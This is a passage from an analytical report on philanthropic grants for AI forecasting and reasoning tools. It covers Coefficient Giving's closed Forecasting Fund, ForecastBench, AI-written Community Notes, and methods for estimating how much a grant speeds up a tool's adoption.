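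The sources disagree most about how much to prioritize AI for philosophy. 80,000 Hours sees a need for more work, because companies have little reason to build sophisticated tools for reasoning about ethics. Forethought fears that people may adopt such tools before anyone can tell whether they help. Finnveden hopes that AI could help people picture the consequences of a moral principle, predict which ways of deliberating would go wrong, and find the factual disagreements behind moral ones. These tasks are safer starting points than asking an AI which moral theory is true, because people can check parts of the work. To go further, developers would have to assume that methods that lead to the truth on checkable questions also do so on questions nobody can check.

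## What funders have tried and what it shows

Philanthropists have tried to speed up the development of these tools with large grants to research groups, open calls for proposals and short fellowships. Most of the money has gone to forecasting, and the largest programme closed in 2026, shortly after inviting proposals for AI tools. A few projects are documented well enough to estimate how much sooner the funding produced results.

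### The largest funder

Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, has supported forecasting for years, with its biggest grants going to the Forecasting Research Institute. Early grants paid for testing forecasting techniques and building a new platform (Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting Research Institute — Science of Forecasting*). Later grants paid for estimating existential risks, finding early warning signs and making forecasts more relevant to policy (*Forecasting Research Institute — General Support*, 2025). Only part of this money paid for AI tools. The timeline's start date for the dedicated programme comes from Longterm Wiki.

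| Date | What happened | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| About December 2022 | Grants to the Forecasting Research Institute | $6.3 million over three years |
| January 2024 | Forecasting becomes an official focus area, with two staff | – |
| February 2025 | New grants to the same institute | $10.1 million over three years |
| 6 February 2026 | Deadline for proposals on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning | $8–10 million planned |
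| 25 February 2026 | Funder announces that it is winding down the Forecasting Fund | Fewer grants than planned |
| 30 March 2026 | Fund becomes inactive | Some grants continue through other funds |

A commenter on the EA Forum put the fund's total grants for 2025 at $15.9 million. If that figure includes the whole February award, one organisation received 63 per cent of the money. Another commenter complained that the funder preferred established organisations to the smaller projects that people in the field found most interesting.

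Work on adoption seems to have been harder to fund. *Why forecasting fails decision makers* describes interest from the Bank of England and from the team that trains Britain's 50,000 policy officials, but no money could be found for the workshops they wanted or to cover the six months their purchasing process would take. This is one disappointed applicant's account, but it fits the history of the US intelligence agencies' prediction market, which produced accurate forecasts that hardly any analysts cited.

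Coefficient Giving's 2026 call for proposals had a similar weakness, because none of its criteria covered when someone else would build the same thing. It offered grants of $100,000 to $1 million for projects lasting six months to two years, so its budget would have covered between 8 and 100 projects. Coefficient Giving judged proposals on their chance of success and their possible effect on high-stakes decisions. Evidence that decision makers wanted the tool also helped, but the funder said this was one of two criteria that a successful proposal could most easily do without.

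### Why the fund closed

The funder announced the wind-down 19 days after the deadline and promised to finish reviewing the proposals. Neither the call nor Coefficient Giving's page about the fund gives a reason for the wind-down or lists the winning projects.

A shortage of money is an unlikely explanation. Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion in 2025, its highest total ever and over 50 per cent more than in 2024 (Berger 2026, *2025 Letter from the CEO*). The call's planned budget was at most 1 per cent of that. The organisation has since expanded its work on AI and biosecurity, and in its 2026 updates it advertises Project Tailwind, which looks for founders to take on neglected AI safety problems. Its leaders apparently decided that forecasting no longer deserved a separate fund.

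Coefficient Giving still makes what it calls "key forecasting grants" through other funds, including Navigating Transformative AI. CSDE's *Coefficient Giving* (2026), a university notice from March, shows that a separate call for courses, fellowships, workshops and other events still covered forecasting and "AI for epistemics". One EA Forum commenter welcomed the change because forecasting projects would probably have to meet the same standards as a fund's other grants. That could remove weak projects, but it could also exclude general-purpose tools whose benefits for AI safety are indirect. The funder had expected most projects under the original call to be of this kind.

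The closure shows that a funder changed its priorities. It isn't evidence against speeding up tools, because the funder didn't compare when the tools arrived with when they would have arrived without its funding, and most of the projects in the call hadn't started.

Some of the projects might have come too late in any case. The call said that general models might match superforecasters before 2030, even without special training. By July 2026, specialised AI systems had roughly matched them on ForecastBench. A six-month project that started that spring would have finished in the autumn, too late to be useful if its only aim was superforecaster accuracy. The call also asked for tools that explain forecasts to officials or break vague questions into ones that people can forecast, and those would still have been useful.

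### Fellows, small teams and newer funds

The Future of Life Foundation's *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* was a cheaper approach, offering people $25,000 to $50,000 each to spend 12 weeks, from July to October 2025, on pilot projects for epistemic and coordination tools. According to a comment on Forethought's newsletter, several of the projects continued, some with more support from the foundation. The organisers hadn't decided whether to run the fellowship again.

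One surviving project is Deep Future, a scenario-planning tool by Gordon Brander. Users answer questions about a possible future, and the tool then analyses the forces that might bring it about. Sempere (2026), in *AI 2040, forecasting founders, capital allocation, the end of OpenPhilanthropy's forecasting programme*, recalls that he met Brander at the fellowship and was amazed by an early version. By April 2026 the tool had a public website and a waiting list. That is a good return on a small stipend, but a waiting list doesn't show that anyone has made a better decision with the tool.

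The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute had much longer to find users. It started in 2019 to build software for researchers trying to do the most good. It created Squiggle, a programming language for estimates with uncertainty, and maintained Guesstimate, a spreadsheet-like tool for the same purpose. In 2026 its founder took a job in AI safety at Google DeepMind, and the institute stopped developing new tools, though it will keep its main ones running.

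The main reasons the founder gave for leaving were too little money for computing power and growing concern that transformative AI might arrive soon. Fundraising had been hard even though the institute mostly asked for much less than $1 million. Most funders in the effective altruism movement preferred areas such as technical AI safety, and two that had taken an interest in this kind of work, the FTX Future Fund and Coefficient Giving's Forecasting Fund, closed fairly quickly. The founder warned anyone planning an incubator that it is easy to create organisations that then have no one to fund them.

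The founder had considered turning the tools into a business, but thought the market was too small and that language models were changing what people need from decision software. Researchers still use Squiggle and Guesstimate, and the institute has enough money for at least four years of basic maintenance. So the grants created lasting tools, but they served a small group of researchers more than governments or AI companies.

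EA Funds launched the Transformative AI Fund in 2026 to help new projects start. It replaces the Long-Term Future Fund, which had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million, an average of about $43,000 each. The new fund starts with about $1 million, and EA Funds expects most grants to be under $150,000. It focuses mainly on technical AI safety and AI governance, with forecasting as a supporting field, so tools for better decisions may receive only a small share.

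EA Funds expects far more money soon. It cites an estimate that new AI wealth could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to what donors intend to give, and it thinks there will then be a shortage of organisations able to use the money. *Closing the LTFF* also mentions that other funders are interested in how to spend billions from AI company employees. The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute's founder agreed that such money might change things but hadn't yet seen it reach this field.

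Private investment is much larger, but it has mostly gone elsewhere. *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* reports that the betting markets Kalshi and Polymarket have each raised billions of dollars. Governments have funded individual projects, such as the US intelligence community's prediction market and Taiwan's deliberation on deepfakes.

### A benchmark from grant to use

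Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — Forecasting Benchmark* records a $100,000 grant to the institute to develop a forecasting test for language models with the lab of Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley. The money came from the funder's work on AI risk, through a call for tests of AI agents. The grant apparently led to ForecastBench, which Karger and colleagues launched in September 2024 and which Coefficient Giving has agreed to support until mid-2027.

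AI developers such as Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind use ForecastBench. The clearest public example of the benchmark informing a decision comes from its funder, Coefficient Giving. In its 2026 call for proposals, Coefficient Giving used a chart by Karger and colleagues to argue that forecasts improve as developers train models with more computing power. It also told applicants proposing another accuracy test to explain how their test would improve on ForecastBench and its rivals.

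Without the grant, people would still have had some evidence that AI forecasters were improving. Metaculus began comparing bots with professional forecasters in the third quarter of 2024, around the time ForecastBench launched. ForecastBench added many more questions and a comparison with superforecasters, which made a trend easier to see. The grant therefore probably did more to improve the evidence than to produce it sooner.

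Metaculus had also received money from Open Philanthropy, so comparing the two projects can suggest what this one grant added, but not what would have happened if no philanthropist had funded either.

It is even harder to tell whether ForecastBench sped up the forecasting systems themselves. Its public ranking may have encouraged companies to work on forecasting, or the companies may have entered systems they were building anyway. Their development records could help settle this if they show when each team began and whether it used the benchmark to choose between methods.

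### A claim checker from grant to use

The first AI-written Community Note that users approved also came from a funded project. X announced in July 2025 that it would admit AI note writers. Anyone could sign up and use any technology, according to BetaNews' *X turns to AI-powered bots to write Community Notes to clarify posts*. In *World's First AI Community Note*, Nathan Young describes building an AI note writer with money from the investor Jaan Tallinn and the Future of Life Foundation. Vitalik Buterin, who proposed d/acc, had provided much of the foundation's funding.

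Young's team used existing commercial models, so the grants mainly paid for the software built around them. After enough users asked for a note on a post, one model searched the web for evidence and another drafted the note. The software then checked that the linked page supported the note and rejected drafts that misunderstood sarcasm or corrected something trivial. Young called the early version "mediocre", but people saw its notes more than 700,000 times in three weeks.

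Young doubts that the team would have done the work without the funding. Young may well be right, but how much the funding sped up the work depends on when somebody else would have done it. In *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes on X*, Mantzarlis (2025) counted eight AI writers by 18 November, roughly 80 days after their notes began to appear. The busiest had written 1,143 notes, and other contributors had rated 174 of them helpful, more than for any human writer.

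If Young's bot was one of the eight, and the other seven each got their first approved note at a random time during those 80 days, the earliest of the seven would come one-eighth of the way through on average, or ten days in. The funding would then have brought the first approved AI note forward by no more than about ten days on average. The true dates could be more bunched or more spread out, but X had invited everyone to take part, so a long delay without the funding seems unlikely.

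Young's work may still have made later AI writers better or quicker to build, because the team published its code and worked with X's engineers. But X's decision to open the system mattered most. Less than a year later, eight AI accounts were writing half of the visible notes, according to Indicator. A funder that had persuaded X to open the system six months earlier would have achieved far more than one that helped a team be the first to use it.

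### Measuring a speed-up

These estimates are guesses made after the event. Funders could make better estimates by recording a few things before they pay. If a tool reaches some milestone on date T₁ with the grant, and that tool or an equally good one would have reached it on date T₀ without the grant, the speed-up is T₀ − T₁. Nobody can observe T₀. The milestone should involve use, such as ten government teams consulting the tool every month, because a tool can sit unused for years after its release.

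**Dated predictions.** Before deciding on a grant, a funder can ask independent forecasters when the milestone would happen with and without the money. Applicants shouldn't make these forecasts, since they gain by claiming that nobody else would build their tool. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers often record predictions about how grants will turn out, so they would only need to add a prediction about what would happen without the grant.

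A wrong prediction can make a grant look much more effective than it was. Suppose a funder had read the "before 2030" remark in the 2026 call as a forecast that AI would match superforecasters at the end of 2029. Specialised systems did so in July 2026, so the funder could have credited its grants with a speed-up of more than three years, even if the grants had achieved nothing.

Forecasting the arrival of similar tools that receive no grant helps to correct this. Suppose forecasters expect both a funded tool and a group of unfunded ones to take 30 months without a grant. The funded tool takes 18 months, 12 fewer than forecast. The unfunded ones take 21 on average, 9 fewer than forecast, because AI progressed faster than expected. The grant therefore sped up the funded tool by an estimated three months.

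Comparing funded projects with unfunded applications is a fair test of funding only if the two groups are alike, and funders choose the projects they think will do best. It is fairer to compare projects that just got a grant with ones that just missed out, or for funders to choose by lottery among proposals that reviewers rate equally.

Coefficient Giving's wind-down may have created a useful comparison of this kind. Because it reduced the number of grants, some proposals may have missed out on funding for reasons unrelated to their quality. If the reviewers kept their scores, they could follow these projects and those that scored just above them for two years. Outsiders could follow at least one applicant, The Unjournal, whose public *Grant Proposal* describes a plan to compare AI reviews of research with more than 100 human evaluations.

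Small speed-ups would still be hard to detect. Suppose the time a project takes to reach its milestone has a standard deviation of 9 months. A funder then needs about 15.7 × (9/δ)² projects in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a speed-up of δ months at the usual level of statistical significance. That means 9 projects in each group for a 12-month speed-up, about 35 for six months and about 140 for three months.

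A funding call with 30 winners and 30 near misses could detect a speed-up of about six and a half months. Forethought expects speed-ups of many months or even years only for neglected tools, and at most a few months for the most profitable ones. One call might be enough to measure the effect on neglected tools, but funders would have to combine their records to measure it for the most profitable ones.

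Some rejected applicants will find money elsewhere or learn from what the winners publish, which makes the grants look less effective than they were. The grants can also look more effective than they were if a company that never applied was about to release a similar tool. Funders therefore need to record when anyone reaches the milestone, whether or not they applied.

A useful adoption record lists who used a tool, when they started, which decision they used it for, what they had relied on before and whether they kept using it. X's public data makes it possible to record much of this for Community Notes, but governments and AI companies often want to keep their use of forecasts secret. The Forecasting Research Institute shows confidential case studies to its funders, who have some interest in believing that their grants worked. An independent reviewer could examine such case studies from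 several organisations and publish only the totals.

The economist Eva Vivalt suggested something similar in the EA Forum debate about forecasting. She would pool confidential cases, then estimate what share of an institution's spending is informed by forecasts and how much the forecasts change it. Suppose an agency spends $1 billion a year, a forecasting tool informs 1 per cent of that, and the tool makes that spending 5 per cent more valuable, a benefit of $500,000 a year. If the agency would have adopted an equally good tool six months later anyway, the grant added only $250,000.

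The Transformative AI Fund could keep such records from its first grants. It plans to publish quarterly reports on what it funded and why, with assessments of impact. It expects to release the first before the end of 2026.
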